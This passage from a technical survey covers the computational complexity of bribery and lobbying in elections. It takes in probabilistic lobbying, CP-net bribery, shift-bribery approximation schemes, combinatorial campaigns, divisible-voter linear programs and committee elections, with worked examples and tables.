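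These results are strong evidence against "virtually impossible", though the parliamentary data may have been easier to handle than members' real opinions would have been. When members were absent or abstained, Bredereck and colleagues assumed that they agreed with most of their party, which probably made the rows more alike. The random data did not rely on this assumption, and most of those cases were still manageable. The lobby's larger obstacle in the German parliament would have been the number of members it had to buy. For about a third of the 67 issues, overturning the result on even one would have meant winning over more than 150 members.

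The difficulty also depends strongly on which quantity is small:

| Small quantity | Difficulty of the lobbying problem |
|---|---|
| Number of voters | FPT |
| Number of issues | FPT |
| Most issues on which any one voter opposes the lobby | FPT |
| Number of voters bought | W[2]-complete |
| Largest gap | W[2]-hard |
| Most issues on which any one voter agrees with the lobby | polynomial up to 2, NP-complete from 3 |

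The result in the third row follows from the one in the second. The lobby is losing every remaining issue, so some voter opposes it on at least half of them. The number of remaining issues is therefore at most twice the quantity in the third row.

The same observation helps when every gap is 1. The lobby buys a voter who opposes it on at least half the issues, then one who opposes it on at least half of those still unwon, and so on. With 20 issues, five purchases are always enough, so the lobby only has to search small groups of voters. This takes more than polynomial time but much less than trying every group. Bredereck and colleagues showed that this case is complete for LOGSNP, a class that researchers believe lies strictly between P (the problems solvable in polynomial time) and the NP-complete problems.

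A lobby that buys a majority of the voters always wins. Deciding whether it can win with just one voter fewer is NP-complete, but this question is of little interest to a lobby that can afford only a few voters.

A lobby may also want to win only some of the issues. The 2012 version shows that this problem is still fixed-parameter tractable when parameterized by the number of issues, or by the combination of the largest gap and the number of issues the lobby wants to win.

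### Paying to make a vote more likely

In the lobbying problem, politicians who take the money vote as they are told. Binkele-Raible and colleagues assume instead that a payment only makes a favourable vote more probable, because politicians still have convictions and hear from other donors. In their model, each politician has a probability of voting yes on each issue and a list of prices for raising that probability in small steps. The lobby wants every issue to pass.

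In this model, the lobby can pay voters in two ways. In "microbribery" it pays a voter for a particular issue. In "voter bribery" it pays a voter a sum that is divided equally among all the issues. There are also two criteria for whether an issue passes, both of which use a threshold such as 50 per cent. Under the strict-majority criterion, an issue passes if more than half the voters each have a probability of supporting it that is above the threshold. Under the average-majority criterion, it passes if the average of the voters' probabilities is above the threshold.

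Their running example has two voters, three issues and a threshold of 50 per cent. The table gives the part of the price list that matters, in dollars:

| Voter and issue | Probability now | To 0.4 | To 0.5 | To 0.6 | To 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1, issue 1 | 0.8 | – | – | – | – |
| Voter 1, issue 2 | 0.3 | 10 | 70 | 100 | 140 |
| Voter 1, issue 3 | 0.5 | – | – | 15 | 25 |
| Voter 2, issue 1 | 0.4 | – | 30 | 40 | 70 |
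| Voter 2, issue 2 | 0.7 | – | – | – | – |
| Voter 2, issue 3 | 0.4 | – | 70 | 90 | 100 |

Under the average criterion, issue 1 already passes with an average of 0.6. Issue 2 is at exactly 0.5 and needs one more step, which costs $10. Issue 3 is at 0.45 and needs two steps, and the cheapest way is to move voter 1 to 0.7 for $25. The total is $35 if the lobby pays per issue. If it pays per voter, it must give voter 1 $75, because only a third of that money goes to issue 3.

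Under the strict criterion, both voters must be above 0.5 on every issue. Paying per issue costs 40 + 100 + 15 + 90 = $245. Paying per voter costs three times the most expensive change each voter needs, which is $300 for voter 1 and $270 for voter 2, or $570 in total.

Neither criterion measures the lobby's chance of winning. If it pays the $245, the two voters decide independently, and an issue needs both votes to pass, the chance that all three issues pass is only about 7 per cent. The strict criterion has this problem with more voters too. If 51 of 101 voters have a 0.6 probability of voting yes and the other 50 have a probability of 0, the issue counts as won, although only about 31 yes votes are likely.

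With payment per issue, the problem can still be solved in polynomial time under both criteria. The average criterion needs more care because a cheap step may come after an expensive one. For voter 1 on issue 2, the steps cost $10, $60 and $30, in that order, and the lobby cannot buy the $30 step without the $60 one. The algorithm considers the voters one at a time and records the lowest cost of buying one step, two steps and so on from the voters considered so far.

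Payment per voter is NP-complete under both criteria, because the lobbying problem is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1. The strict-majority version is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is the budget. This is consistent with the W[2]-completeness result because the model splits the money equally among the issues, in whole dollars. Bribing anybody therefore costs at least one dollar per issue, so a small budget is only enough when there are few issues. When Binkele-Raible and colleagues used the budget per issue as the parameter instead, the problem was again W[2]-complete.

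The lobby can also give each issue a weight and aim for a minimum total weight. The problem is then NP-complete even under payment per issue, because choosing which issues to pay for is the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items within a size limit. Like knapsack, the lobby's problem is easy when the budget is a small number.

### When one answer depends on another

A referendum table gives each voter one fixed answer per question, but real preferences on one issue often depend on the outcome of another, as when a diner's choice of wine depends on the main course. A CP-net (conditional preference network) records such preferences with an arrow from each issue to those that depend on it and a list of statements giving the preferred answer in each situation, other things being equal. It can often describe a voter's preferences over all 2ᵐ possible outcomes of m yes/no issues in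 a few lines.

Mattei, Pini and colleagues (2012), in *Bribery in Voting Over Combinatorial Domains Is Easy*, studied a briber who pays voters to reverse statements in their CP-nets. Dorn and Krüger (2014), in *On the Hardness of Bribery Variants in Voting with CP-Nets*, continued this work with the example of two friends planning a holiday. Alice prefers summer to winter. She would rather hike in Italy in summer and ski in Austria in winter. Bob also prefers summer, and always prefers Italy to Austria. He prefers skiing to hiking only in Italy in winter. Both friends' first choice is hiking in Italy in summer.

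Suppose a briber wants each of them to put skiing in Austria in winter first. For Alice, reversing one statement is enough, because once the season is winter she already prefers Austria and skiing. Bob has to reverse three: the season, the country, and his preference for hiking in Austria in winter. Mattei and colleagues' five pricing schemes give different prices for these changes:

| Scheme | What the voter charges | Alice | Bob |
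|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 for any amount of change | 1 | 1 |
| Flip | 1 for each reversed statement | 1 | 3 |
| Level | more for reversing a statement that others depend on | 2 | 5 |
| Any | a separate price for each reversed statement | price of one | sum of three |
| Distance | the number of outcomes the voter ranks above the new one | 4 | 7 |

In the level scheme, an issue that depends on nothing is at level 1, one that depends only on level-1 issues is at level 2, and so on. With two levels, a reversal costs 2 at level 1 and 1 at level 2. Bob's season and country are at level 1 and his activity is at level 2, so he charges 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. The distance scheme needs a full ranking of the eight outcomes. The prices in the table apply if both friends care most about the season, then the country, then the activity. Each voter may also have a multiplier that applies to all their prices.

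The voters can reach a decision in two ways. In sequential majority, they vote on one issue at a time in a fixed order, and each takes the earlier results as given. The order must suit everybody, so that nobody's answer depends on a later issue. One-step rules treat each complete outcome as a candidate and apply plurality, veto or t-Approval. Mattei and colleagues' results for t-Approval cover values of t that are powers of two. The table combines their results with those of Dorn and Krüger:

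| Rule | Equal | Flip | Level | Any | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential majority | NP-complete | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | open |
| One-step rules | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Sequential majority, weighted voters | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

The first row again contrasts paying per vote with paying per voter. Under flip, level and any, voters charge separately for each issue, so the briber can go through the issues in order and buy the cheapest votes on each. Under equal prices, one payment covers a voter's changes on every issue, and Mattei and colleagues proved this case hard by translating the lobbying problem into it. The last row assumes that voters have their own multipliers. Without these multipliers, the flip scheme is easy for weighted voters too.

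For one-step plurality, Mattei and colleagues adapted Faliszewski's method of routing votes through a network. The original method lists every candidate, which is impractical here because 20 issues produce more than a million outcomes. With n voters, the briber needs to consider only the outcomes that already have votes and, for each voter, the n cheapest outcomes that have none. The other n − 1 voters cannot use up all n of these, so the briber can always move an unwanted vote to an empty one without creating a rival.

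They could not find these cheapest outcomes efficiently under level prices, and conjectured that the problem was hard when the briber may change dependent issues. Dorn and Krüger showed that this problem is easy, as is the case with a separate price for each statement. One way to list the n cheapest sets of reversals, out of up to 2ᵐ, is to add the issues one at a time and keep only the n cheapest sets found so far. A discarded set is never needed later, because adding the same reversals to the n cheaper sets gives n sets that are still cheaper.

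The distance scheme under sequential majority remained open. Dorn and Krüger also found that weighted voters make most of the one-step cases NP-complete. With unweighted voters, "negative" bribery, in which the briber may not buy votes for the preferred outcome, is about as easy as ordinary bribery. *Often harder than in the Constructive Case* (2015) finds that, with CP-nets, bribing voters to stop a particular outcome from winning is often harder than bribing them to make one win.

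### Preferences expressed as scores

Whether bribery is "easy", as in Mattei and colleagues' title, depends on how voters express their preferences and set their prices. *Bribery in Voting With Soft Constraints* (Pini, Rossi and Venable, 2013) studies a different format, in which each voter scores parts of an outcome, such as single answers and pairs of answers. In the "fuzzy" version, an outcome is as good as its worst-scoring part. In the "weighted" version, the scores are penalties, and the outcome with the lowest total is best.

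The briber asks a voter to make a particular outcome their top choice. The voter may charge a flat fee, or a price that grows with the difference between that outcome's score and the best score. Suppose a voter's best outcome scores 0.5, and the outcome the briber wants scores 0.4 because one of its parts scores 0.4 and the rest score higher. If the price is the difference in hundredths, the voter charges 10. Two other schemes add a smaller charge, one for the number of parts that must change and the other for the size of the changes.

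Pini and colleagues found that one-step plurality is again easy to bribe, but when voters decide one issue at a time, by plurality, approval voting or Borda, bribery is NP-complete under most of the pricing schemes. With flat fees and with prices based on the difference in scores, it is also W[2]-complete when parameterized by the budget. The proof is again a reduction from the lobbying problem. A payment for a whole outcome can change a voter's answers on several issues at once, as buying a whole voter does in that problem.

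Pini and colleagues describe the sequential rules as resistant to bribery, but the worst-case objection applies here too, because the hardness comes from the lobbying problem, which Bredereck and colleagues solved quickly on parliamentary votes. One-step plurality can be vulnerable when there are far more outcomes than voters. First choices may then be so scattered that two or three votes are enough to win, so a briber has very few voters to pay.

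## Finding the cheapest shift: algorithms from 2010 to 2026

Shift bribery under Borda is NP-hard even with only one seat, so researchers have looked for fast algorithms that find a bribe close to the minimum cost, and for kinds of election in which the exact minimum is practical to compute.

### Spending at most twice the minimum

Elkind and colleagues found a 2-approximation for Borda in 2009. Elkind and Faliszewski extended it in 2010 to every rule that awards points by position, and to elections with weighted voters. When p moves up one place under such a rule, the candidate it passes loses as many points as p gains, so over a whole bribe no rival loses more points than p gains. If the cheapest successful bribe gives p k extra points, no rival started more than 2k points ahead of p. Any set of shifts that gives p 2k extra points therefore makes p win.

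The briber can thus ignore the rivals and look for cheap points. However, 2k points may cost far more than twice as much as k points, because the cheap ones may run out. The algorithm deals with this by buying in two rounds:

1. Choose two sums, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂.
2. Spend up to ℓ₁ on the shifts that give p the most points.
3. Starting from the changed votes, spend up to ℓ₂ on the further shifts that give p the most points. A voter who has already taken money charges only the difference between the old price and the new one.
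4. If p now wins, record ℓ₁ + ℓ₂.
5. Repeat this for every pair of sums and keep the lowest total.

The algorithm finds the best purchase for a given sum voter by voter, like the method for weighted bribery with small prices.

To see why the result costs at most twice the minimum, suppose the cheapest successful bribe costs C and gives k points to p, and take ℓ₁ = C. The first round then gives p at least k points, because the cheapest bribe was one of its options. Some of the shifts it buys may also belong to the cheapest bribe. Suppose these shared shifts give j points to p.

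After the shared shifts alone, the rest of the cheapest bribe would make p win by adding k − j points. By the same reasoning as before, any purchases that add 2(k − j) points beyond those from the shared shifts are enough. The first round has already added at least k − j of them. The briber can still buy the rest of the cheapest bribe for at most C, so a second round with budget C adds at least another k − j. Candidate p then wins at a total cost of at most 2C.

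In the five-voter election with one seat and unit prices, a leads p by four points, so moving p up any four places is enough. The cheapest bribe costs 3, but the algorithm may return one that costs 3 or 4, depending on how it chooses between purchases that give p equally many points. Moving p to the top of v2's ranking costs 3 and ties p with a on 8 points. Moving p past b in v1's ranking and past b and c in v4's also costs 3, but leaves a ahead by 9 points to 8.

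The number of sums to try grows with the size of the prices, so this version is slow when prices are large. Elkind and Faliszewski round the prices to coarser units, which gives a factor slightly above 2, and then use a further argument to bring it back to 2. They also suggest that an advertiser who wants more clicks than any competitor could use the method, treating the advertisements as candidates, the search terms as weighted voters, and the click rates for each position on the page as points.

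### Approximation schemes

Faliszewski, Manurangsi and Sornat (2019), in *Approximation and Hardness of Shift-Bribery*, gave the first polynomial-time approximation scheme for the same rules.

The idea is simplest under Borda with unit prices. Suppose the cheapest bribe moves p up k places in total. Then p gains k points, and its rivals together lose k. A rival who starts more than 1.1k points ahead of p must lose more than 0.1k points, so there are fewer than ten such rivals. With so few, the algorithm can work out exactly which shifts take enough points from each of them. It then moves p up another 0.1k places, wherever there is room. Now p has gained 1.1k points, which is enough to catch everybody else even if they lose nothing, and the total cost is at most 1.1k. The algorithm doesn't know k in advance, but k lies between half of p's deficit and the whole of it, so it tries each value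 in that range.

A second algorithm for the same case uses a linear program, which minimizes a sum under conditions that are also sums and allows the unknowns to be fractions. Here, that means p may move up in only part of a vote. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time. Faliszewski and colleagues include only the rivals who start more than k + √k points ahead, of whom there are at most √k. A suitably chosen solution splits at most one voter for each of these rivals. Cancelling the fractional shifts loses p little ground, and √k extra places make up for it. If the cheapest bribe costs 10,000, this algorithm spends at most 10,100.

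With arbitrary prices the briber cannot count on buying a few extra places cheaply, because the next place may cost more than all the earlier ones. Faliszewski and colleagues therefore solve a linear program for the whole election, increase every fraction in the solution by a small proportion ε, and use a second linear program to deal with the rivals who are still ahead, of whom there are fewer than 1/ε. The second solution splits fewer than 1 + 1/ε voters, and the briber buys those shifts whole. The cost is at most

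(1 + ε) × the minimum + (1 + 1/ε) × the highest price in the election.

If the minimum is 1,000,000, no price is above 10 and ε is 0.01, this comes to 1,011,010, about 1.1 per cent too much.

The second term may be large when a few voters charge a great deal. The full scheme removes it by first trying every set of payments to the most expensive voters in the cheapest bribe. For a guarantee of 10 per cent, the proof does this for every group of 800 voters. That counts as polynomial time because 800 does not depend on the size of the election, but no computer could do it. The scheme settles a theoretical question, but the simpler algorithm before it is more likely to be useful.

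If every voter charges 1 for any move, the briber can use a much simpler method, which is to repeatedly pay whichever voter ranks p lowest to put p first. Faliszewski and colleagues proved that this costs at most 1.5 times the minimum, plus 1.

### Copeland, where nearly enough is worth nothing

Copeland's rule compares each pair of candidates head to head. A candidate earns one point for each rival whom a majority of voters rank lower, and a fixed fraction of a point for each tie. Passing a rival changes nothing until p has done so in enough votes to win or tie that contest, whereas under Borda every place that p climbs narrows the gap to every rival.

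*Prices Matter for the Parameterized Complexity of Shift Bribery* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2015) shows the consequences with a proof that starts from the problem of finding h people who all know one another. Each person becomes a candidate, and each pair of acquaintances becomes a voter who ranks those two first and second, then p, and charges 1 for any move. Other voters, too expensive to buy, leave p trailing the leader by h points. Their votes also mean that, to beat any one person head-to-head, p must pass that person in h − 1 votes.

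The budget is h(h − 1)/2, so if h is 4, the briber can buy six voters. Since p can pass two people in each vote, it can make 12 passes, exactly enough to pass four people three times each. This works only if the six voters represent the six pairs among four people who all know one another. If even one of those pairs is missing, p wins at most three of the four contests it needs.

Faliszewski and colleagues used a similar construction to show that the minimum cost is hard even to approximate. They started from the problem of choosing a given number of points in a network with as many links as possible between them. Under a standard assumption about how long logical puzzles take to solve, no polynomial-time algorithm for Copeland shift bribery can guarantee a cost within any constant factor of the minimum, even with unit prices. The best known algorithm guarantees a factor that grows linearly.

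### How the price list changes the difficulty

Bredereck and colleagues compared five families of price functions. Unit prices are the simplest. Under convex prices, each further place costs at least as much as the one before, so one, two and three places might cost 1, 3 and 6. All-or-nothing prices are the same for any distance. Prices are sortable if, among voters with the same ranking, a voter who charges more than another for some distance also charges more for every longer distance. The briber can then order these voters by price and always start with the cheapest. The fifth family has no restrictions. Unit prices are both convex and sortable, and all-or-nothing prices are sortable.

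The table gives the results for Borda as they stood in the 2015 paper:

| Small quantity | Unit | Convex | Sortable | All-or-nothing | Arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places p moves in total | FPT | FPT | FPT | FPT | FPT |
| Budget | FPT | FPT | W[2]-hard | W[2]-hard | W[2]-hard |
| Voters who receive money | W[2]-hard | W[2]-hard | W[2]-hard | W[2]-hard | W[2]-hard |
| Number of voters | W[1]-hard | W[1]-hard | W[1]-hard | FPT | W[1]-hard |
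| Number of candidates | FPT | XP | FPT | FPT | XP |

The first row holds because p can catch up only if few rivals are far ahead. If p moves up t places in total, every rival that starts more than t points ahead must lose at least one point, so there can be at most t of them. For each set of these rivals and each distance, the briber needs to consider only the t cheapest voters for whom moving p that distance passes exactly that set. With t = 5, this leaves at most 960 voters, however large the electorate. Trying every combination of them could still take about 8 × 10¹⁴ steps. The 2019 paper by Faliszewski and colleagues gives a faster method, which records how many points each leading rival has lost. With t = 5, it has to distinguish at most 1,024 combinations of losses.

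The effect of prices is clearest in the budget row. If each place costs at least 1, a budget of 5 moves p at most five places, and the method for small t applies. With all-or-nothing prices, a payment of 1 may move p past a hundred rivals. The budget then limits only how many voters receive money, and choosing them is as hard as covering a large set with a few smaller ones.

This also explains why greater accuracy takes less computation under unit prices. For these prices, Faliszewski and colleagues found an approximation scheme in which greater accuracy multiplies the running time but does not raise the exponent of the input size. A similar scheme for all-or-nothing prices would give exact answers for small budgets. With a budget of 10, for example, an error below one tenth would be enough. The problem would then be fixed-parameter tractable for the budget, which the hardness result all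 but rules out.

When there are few candidates, there are few different rankings, so an algorithm must decide how many voters with each ranking to shift and how far. If prices are sortable, voters with the same ranking fall in the same order from cheapest to most expensive at every distance, which settles which of them to choose. With arbitrary prices, the voter who is cheapest to shift by one place may be the most expensive to shift by two, and in 2015 the best algorithms had running times with an exponent that grew with the number of candidates. Faliszewski and colleagues mention later work in which the problem is tractable with few candidates, even under Copeland.

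### Few voters

The exact Borda problem is hard when there are few voters, as work on committees in 2016 showed, but Bredereck and colleagues found an approximation scheme for this case. It works under Copeland too, so the obstacle to approximation there disappears when the electorate is small. With n voters, m candidates and an allowed error of ε, it has three steps:

1. Guess M, the largest sum that the cheapest bribe pays to any one voter. Every possible value is some voter's price for some distance, so there are at most n × m guesses.
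2. Take εM/n as a new unit of money and round every price up to a whole number of units. A voter whose price is at most M now charges at most n/ε units, rounded up.
3. Go through every way of allotting units to the voters, move p as far as each allotment pays for, and keep the cheapest one that makes p win.

Rounding adds less than one unit, εM/n, per voter, so the total error across n voters is less than εM. The cheapest bribe costs at least M, so the error is less than a fraction ε of that cost.

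With five voters and an error of 10 per cent, there are about 345 million allotments for each guess. If the voters rank 1,000 candidates, there are about 1.7 trillion allotments across all guesses, while an exhaustive search would try up to 10¹⁵ shift actions.

### Campaigns that reach many voters at once

So far the briber has approached voters one by one, but a television advertisement reaches many people and may put some of them off. Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues (2016), in *Large-Scale Election Campaigns*, called this problem combinatorial shift bribery. Each campaign action has a cost and a list of effects, one for each voter, which may be positive or negative. For each voter, the effects of all the actions the briber buys are added up, and thresholds determine how many places p moves up or down in that voter's ranking.

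In their example, three voters use the Borda rule:

| Voter | Ranking | Advertisement | Meeting | Ranking after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c, b, p, a | p up one | – | c, p, b, a |
| 2 | b, a, c, p | – | p up one | b, a, p, c |
| 3 | p, a, b, c | p down one | – | a, p, b, c |

At first b has 6 points and the others have 4. The advertisement alone leaves p on 4 points, behind a and b on 5. The meeting alone gives p 5 points, still one behind b. Together they produce a three-way tie between a, b and p on 5 points, even though the advertisement moves p out of first place in one vote.

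In ordinary shift bribery, a briber with unlimited money can always win by paying every voter to put p first. In the combinatorial version, Bredereck and colleagues proved that deciding whether p can win is NP-hard, even with five voters, two candidates and no limit on spending. The proof reduces from the problem of deciding whether some numbers in a list add up to zero. Voters 1 and 2 prefer p to the rival d, and the other three prefer d. Each number z in the list becomes an action with effect z on voter 1, −z on voter 2 and 1 on voter 3.

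Buying any action wins voter 3, who gives p a majority if voters 1 and 2 stay loyal. But voter 1 defects if the numbers on the bought actions add up to less than zero, and voter 2 defects if they add up to more than zero. With the numbers 9, 4, 3 and −7, the briber succeeds by buying the actions numbered 4, 3 and −7, which add up to zero.

This proof needs large numbers, as the Partition proof for weighted bribery did, but Bredereck and colleagues also prove hardness without them. With two candidates, and actions that each gain p one voter and lose p another, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any approximation factor unless P equals NP. An approximation algorithm must return a successful bribe whenever one exists, so it would also decide whether p can win at all, which is NP-hard.

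If no action can hurt p, this obstacle disappears, because the briber can check whether buying every action makes p win. The problem is still hard, even with two candidates. If each advertisement wins over a certain group of voters, winning enough voters with the fewest advertisements is W[2]-hard when parameterized by the number of advertisements. The lobbying problem reverses this setup, with one payment winning one voter on many issues. Approximation algorithms exist for some restricted cases. If each action moves p up one place in the rankings of two voters, a polynomial-time algorithm achieves an approximation factor of 2. If each action reaches z neighbouring voters, as posters in a street might, the factor is z under plurality and 2z under Borda.

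### Voters as divisible masses

In the continuous model, which Koutecký and colleagues proposed in August 2026, the briber can pay any fraction of a type, a group of people with the same ranking and the same prices. Shift bribery under Borda then becomes a linear program. Let μᵢ be the mass of type i, and let xᵢ,ₛ be the part of that mass in which p moves up s places. The briber's problem is to

minimise the sum of πᵢ(s) × xᵢ,ₛ over all types i and distances s

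subject to three conditions:

- xᵢ,₀ + xᵢ,₁ + xᵢ,₂ + … = μᵢ for every type i, so that everybody is accounted for
- no xᵢ,ₛ is negative
- p's final score is at least as high as each rival's

The last condition is also a sum. For each unit of mass in xᵢ,ₛ, candidate p gains s points, and each rival that p passes by moving up s places in that ranking loses one point. With m candidates there are at most m unknowns per type, so the program stays small. The prices may be of any kind.

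In the five-voter election, each voter becomes a type of mass 1. There are 15 unknowns. For a, who starts with 9 points to p's 5, the condition is

5 + (all the places p gains) ≥ 9 − (x₁,₂ + x₂,₃ + x₃,₂ + x₃,₃),

because p passes a by moving up two places in v1's ranking, three in v2's, or two or three in v3's.

With unit prices, the briber pays 2 to move p to the top of v1's ranking and 2/3 to move p past c and a in one third of v3's vote. The total is 8/3, compared with 3 if votes can't be split. Candidates a, c and p then tie on 7⅔ points, and b has 7.

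No cheaper bribe exists. Candidate a leads p by four points, and each place p climbs closes the gap by one point, or by two if p passes a. In every ranking where a is above p, at least one other candidate is between them, so at most half of the places p climbs can take it past a. The gap therefore closes by at most 1½ points per place on average, and closing four points takes at least 4 ÷ 1½ = 8/3 places.

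A voter can't be split into thirds, but a large electorate contains many voters with similar rankings. Suppose three voters hold each of the five rankings. The scores are then 27 for a, 24 each for b and c, and 15 for p. Repeating the original bribe three times would cost 9. The briber can instead spend 8, paying 6 to move p to the top in all three copies of v1 and 2 to move p up two places in one copy of v3. Candidates a, c and p then tie on 23 points.

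The same thing happens in the elections from the Borda hardness proof. Take six elements and the sets {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {2, 4, 6} and {3, 5, 6}. Any two sets share an element, so no two cover all six, and the cheapest bribe costs 3, which exceeds the briber's budget of 2. Paying half of each of the four voters would cost 2 and take exactly one point from every element, as an exact cover would. If every voter is duplicated, the briber can do this with whole voters by paying one from each pair, which costs 4 instead of 6.

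### What is left of the protection

These results remove most of the protection that NP-hardness seemed to offer a large Borda electorate. Suppose 15 million people vote in the same proportions as the five voters. The cheapest bribe then costs exactly 8 million, and a linear program with 15 unknowns finds it. Even if all the rankings differed and the minimum were still 8 million, the 2019 algorithm for unit prices would overspend by less than 2,829, or about 0.04 per cent. The error in a briber's estimates of voters' prices would almost certainly be larger.

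Other price lists lead to much the same result. For arbitrary prices, Faliszewski and colleagues solve a linear program that is the divisible problem written in different variables, and they measure the cost of rounding against its solution. So if an electorate grows while its mix of voters and their prices stay the same, the cost per voter approaches the divisible minimum. This argument fails when a few voters have a lot of influence, as in a shareholder meeting or a small jury, and the original hardness proofs are more relevant there.

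Dividing voters into types does not make every kind of bribery easy. In swap bribery, the briber may reorder all m candidates, so voters of one type can end up with any of m! rankings, and a program with a variable for each ranking is too large to write out. It can still be solved if there is a quick way to find the single ranking most worth buying at a given stage. Koutecký and colleagues showed that when each swap has its own price, this step contains an NP-hard scheduling problem, in which some jobs must come before others and delaying some jobs is penalized more than delaying others. They also proved that swap bribery under Borda with such prices stays NP-hard even if only one type of voter accepts money. The difficulty comes from rearranging a single ranking, so having more voters does not make the problem easier.

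If each swap costs 1, the difficulty disappears because moving p up is always optimal. In the intermediate case, each type has one price for all swaps, but the prices differ between types. This case is open for Borda, and Koutecký and colleagues report that the underlying puzzle "resisted many proof attempts by both humans and AI". Their method does not cover Copeland either. Under Borda, p wins if one list of inequalities holds, but Copeland has a separate list for each combination of contests that p might win, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of candidates.

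These remaining obstacles arise only with many candidates, so they give little protection to a mass election with a handful of them. With five candidates there are only 120 rankings, and the linear program for swap bribery is small enough to write out in full, whatever the prices. Combinatorial campaigns, however, can be hard even with two candidates, and the divisible model does not cover them because it prices each voter's change separately. In a national election, a campaign manager is more likely to face a hard calculation when choosing among advertisements that please some voters and annoy others than when deciding whom to pay for a place in a ranking.

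## 2016: buying one seat on a committee

It is easier for a briber to get candidate p onto a committee than to make p win outright, because with k seats to fill, p can finish behind k − 1 rivals and still get in. In a 2016 paper on committee elections, published in a journal version in 2021, Bredereck and colleagues asked whether the cheapest bribe is also easier to find. Until then, researchers had studied such campaign spending only for single winners. Finding the cheapest bribe stays easy under SNTV and Bloc but becomes harder under k-Borda, even though extra seats can only lower the price.

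### What counts as success

The committee version of shift bribery is the problem of deciding whether some shift action that costs at most the budget B puts p in at least one winning committee. When the committee size k is 1, this is the single-winner problem, so a hardness proof for a single winner also applies to the committee version.

Under SNTV, Bloc and k-Borda, the k candidates with the most points win, so candidate p belongs to some winning committee exactly when at most k − 1 candidates have more points than p. The briber therefore never has to list the winning committees, of which there are more than 137 billion when 40 candidates tie for 20 seats.

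The stricter standard requires p to be in every winning committee, so at most k − 1 rivals may have at least as many points as p. An algorithm only needs to require that p finish strictly ahead of every candidate left out.

Bredereck and colleagues left the larger problem of winning seats for several allies at once to later work. Allies compete with each other, because under Borda an ally loses a point whenever the briber moves another ally past it in a vote.

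### The price of a seat in the five-voter election

The five voters rank the candidates as follows: v1 has a, b, p, c; v2 has a, c, b, p; v3 has b, a, c, p; v4 has c, b, p, a; and v5 has p, c, a, b. There are two seats, and each voter charges 1 for each place they move p up in their ranking.

Under SNTV the seat costs nothing, because p already ties for second place with one first choice.

Under Bloc, a, b and c have three points each and p has one. One more point would not be enough for p, because it would come from only one rival and leave at least two with three points. So p needs two more. The cheapest are in the votes of v1 and v4, where p is third and needs to move up only one place. Buying both costs 2 and leaves a, c and p tied at three points.

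Under k-Borda, a has 9 points, b and c have 8, and p has 5. Moving p up one place gives it 6 points, which leaves at least two rivals ahead. Moving p up two places gives it 7 points, which is enough if b and c each lose one. For example, the briber can move p past b in v1's vote and past c in v3's. This again costs 2, compared with 3 when there is only one seat.

Each of these two bribes fails under the other rule:

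| Bribe | Points counted by | a | b | c | p | Does p get a seat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 and v4, one place each | Bloc | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | yes, in a three-way tie |
| v1 and v4, one place each | k-Borda | 9 | 6 | 8 | 7 | no |
| v1 and v3, one place each | Bloc | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | no |
| v1 and v3, one place each | k-Borda | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | yes, in a three-way tie |

The Bloc bribe takes both points from b. That is enough under Bloc, where p wins the seat by reaching three points, but under k-Borda p has to draw level with two rivals, and this bribe leaves c's score unchanged. The k-Borda bribe moves p from fourth to third place in v3's vote, which gives p no points under Bloc because only the top two places count.

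Four other bribes of cost 2 also succeed under k-Borda: two places in v2's vote, two places in v4's, or one place in v3's together with one in either v2's or v4's. None of them works under Bloc, where the only successful bribe at that price is to pay v1 and v4. That bribe fails under k-Borda, so a campaign manager who mistook one rule for the other would waste the money.

Ties account for much of how cheap the seat is. If p has to be in every winning committee, the prices rise:

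| Rule | p in at least one winning committee | p in every winning committee |
|---|---|---|
| SNTV | 0 | 2 |
| Bloc | 2 | 3 |
| k-Borda | 2 | 3 |

Under SNTV, the briber pays 2 to move p to the top of v1's vote. Under Bloc, the briber pays v1 to move p up one place and v2 to move p up two, which leaves a and p with 3 points each and b and c with 2 each. Under k-Borda, the briber adds a second place in v3's vote to the original bribe, so a and p finish with 8 points each and b and c with 7 each.

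Under SNTV and k-Borda, an extra seat never makes p's seat more expensive, because the points stay the same and p can be elected even if it finishes one place lower. Under Bloc it can, because the number of seats also sets how many candidates each voter supports. Suppose five voters have the rankings p, x, y, z; p, y, x, z; x, y, z, p; y, x, z, p; and z, x, y, p. With one seat, p wins with two first places and the briber pays nothing. With two seats, x has four points, y has three and p still has two, so p loses. Getting p elected then costs 2, for example by moving p up two places in the third vote.

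### SNTV and Bloc: guessing the final score

As under single-winner t-Approval, only one purchase from each voter makes sense. Under SNTV the briber moves p to first place, and under Bloc to place k, the lowest that earns a point. Bredereck and colleagues therefore use the same trick of trying every possible final score r for p:

1. List the rivals who have more than r points. If there are at most k − 1 of them, go to step 4.
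2. For each of these rivals, add up what it costs to bring them down to r points by buying the cheapest suitable votes.
3. Spare the k − 1 rivals who would cost the most, and bring the others down.
4. If p still has fewer than r points, buy the cheapest remaining votes until p has r.

The answer is the cheapest result over all values of r. There are at most n + 1 values, so the method is fast for any prices.

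In the five-voter election under Bloc, p starts with one point. If p's target score r is 1, the briber has to bring two of the three rivals down to one point, but can do this only for b, whom p can push out of both v1's and v4's top two. If r is 2, bringing b down costs 1 and bringing down either a or c costs 2, for a total of 3. If r is 3, no rival is above p's target, and the briber buys the two cheapest votes for 2. Higher targets cost 4 or more, so the minimum is 2.

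Step 3 needs a correction, because sparing the most expensive rivals does not always give the cheapest bribe. The votes bought from a rival also count towards p's own total. Suppose seven voters fill two seats under SNTV. Rival x has three first places, rival y has four, and p has none. One of x's supporters charges 5, two of y's supporters charge 3 each, and everybody else charges 100. To win a seat with two votes, p has to bring either x or y down to two votes, which costs 5 for x and 6 for y. The method spares y and buys x's supporter, but p then needs a second vote, which costs another 3, for a total of 8. Buying y's two cheap supporters costs only 6 and gives p both votes. That leaves x with three votes and y and p with two each, so p ties for the second seat. No other value of r brings the method's answer below 8.

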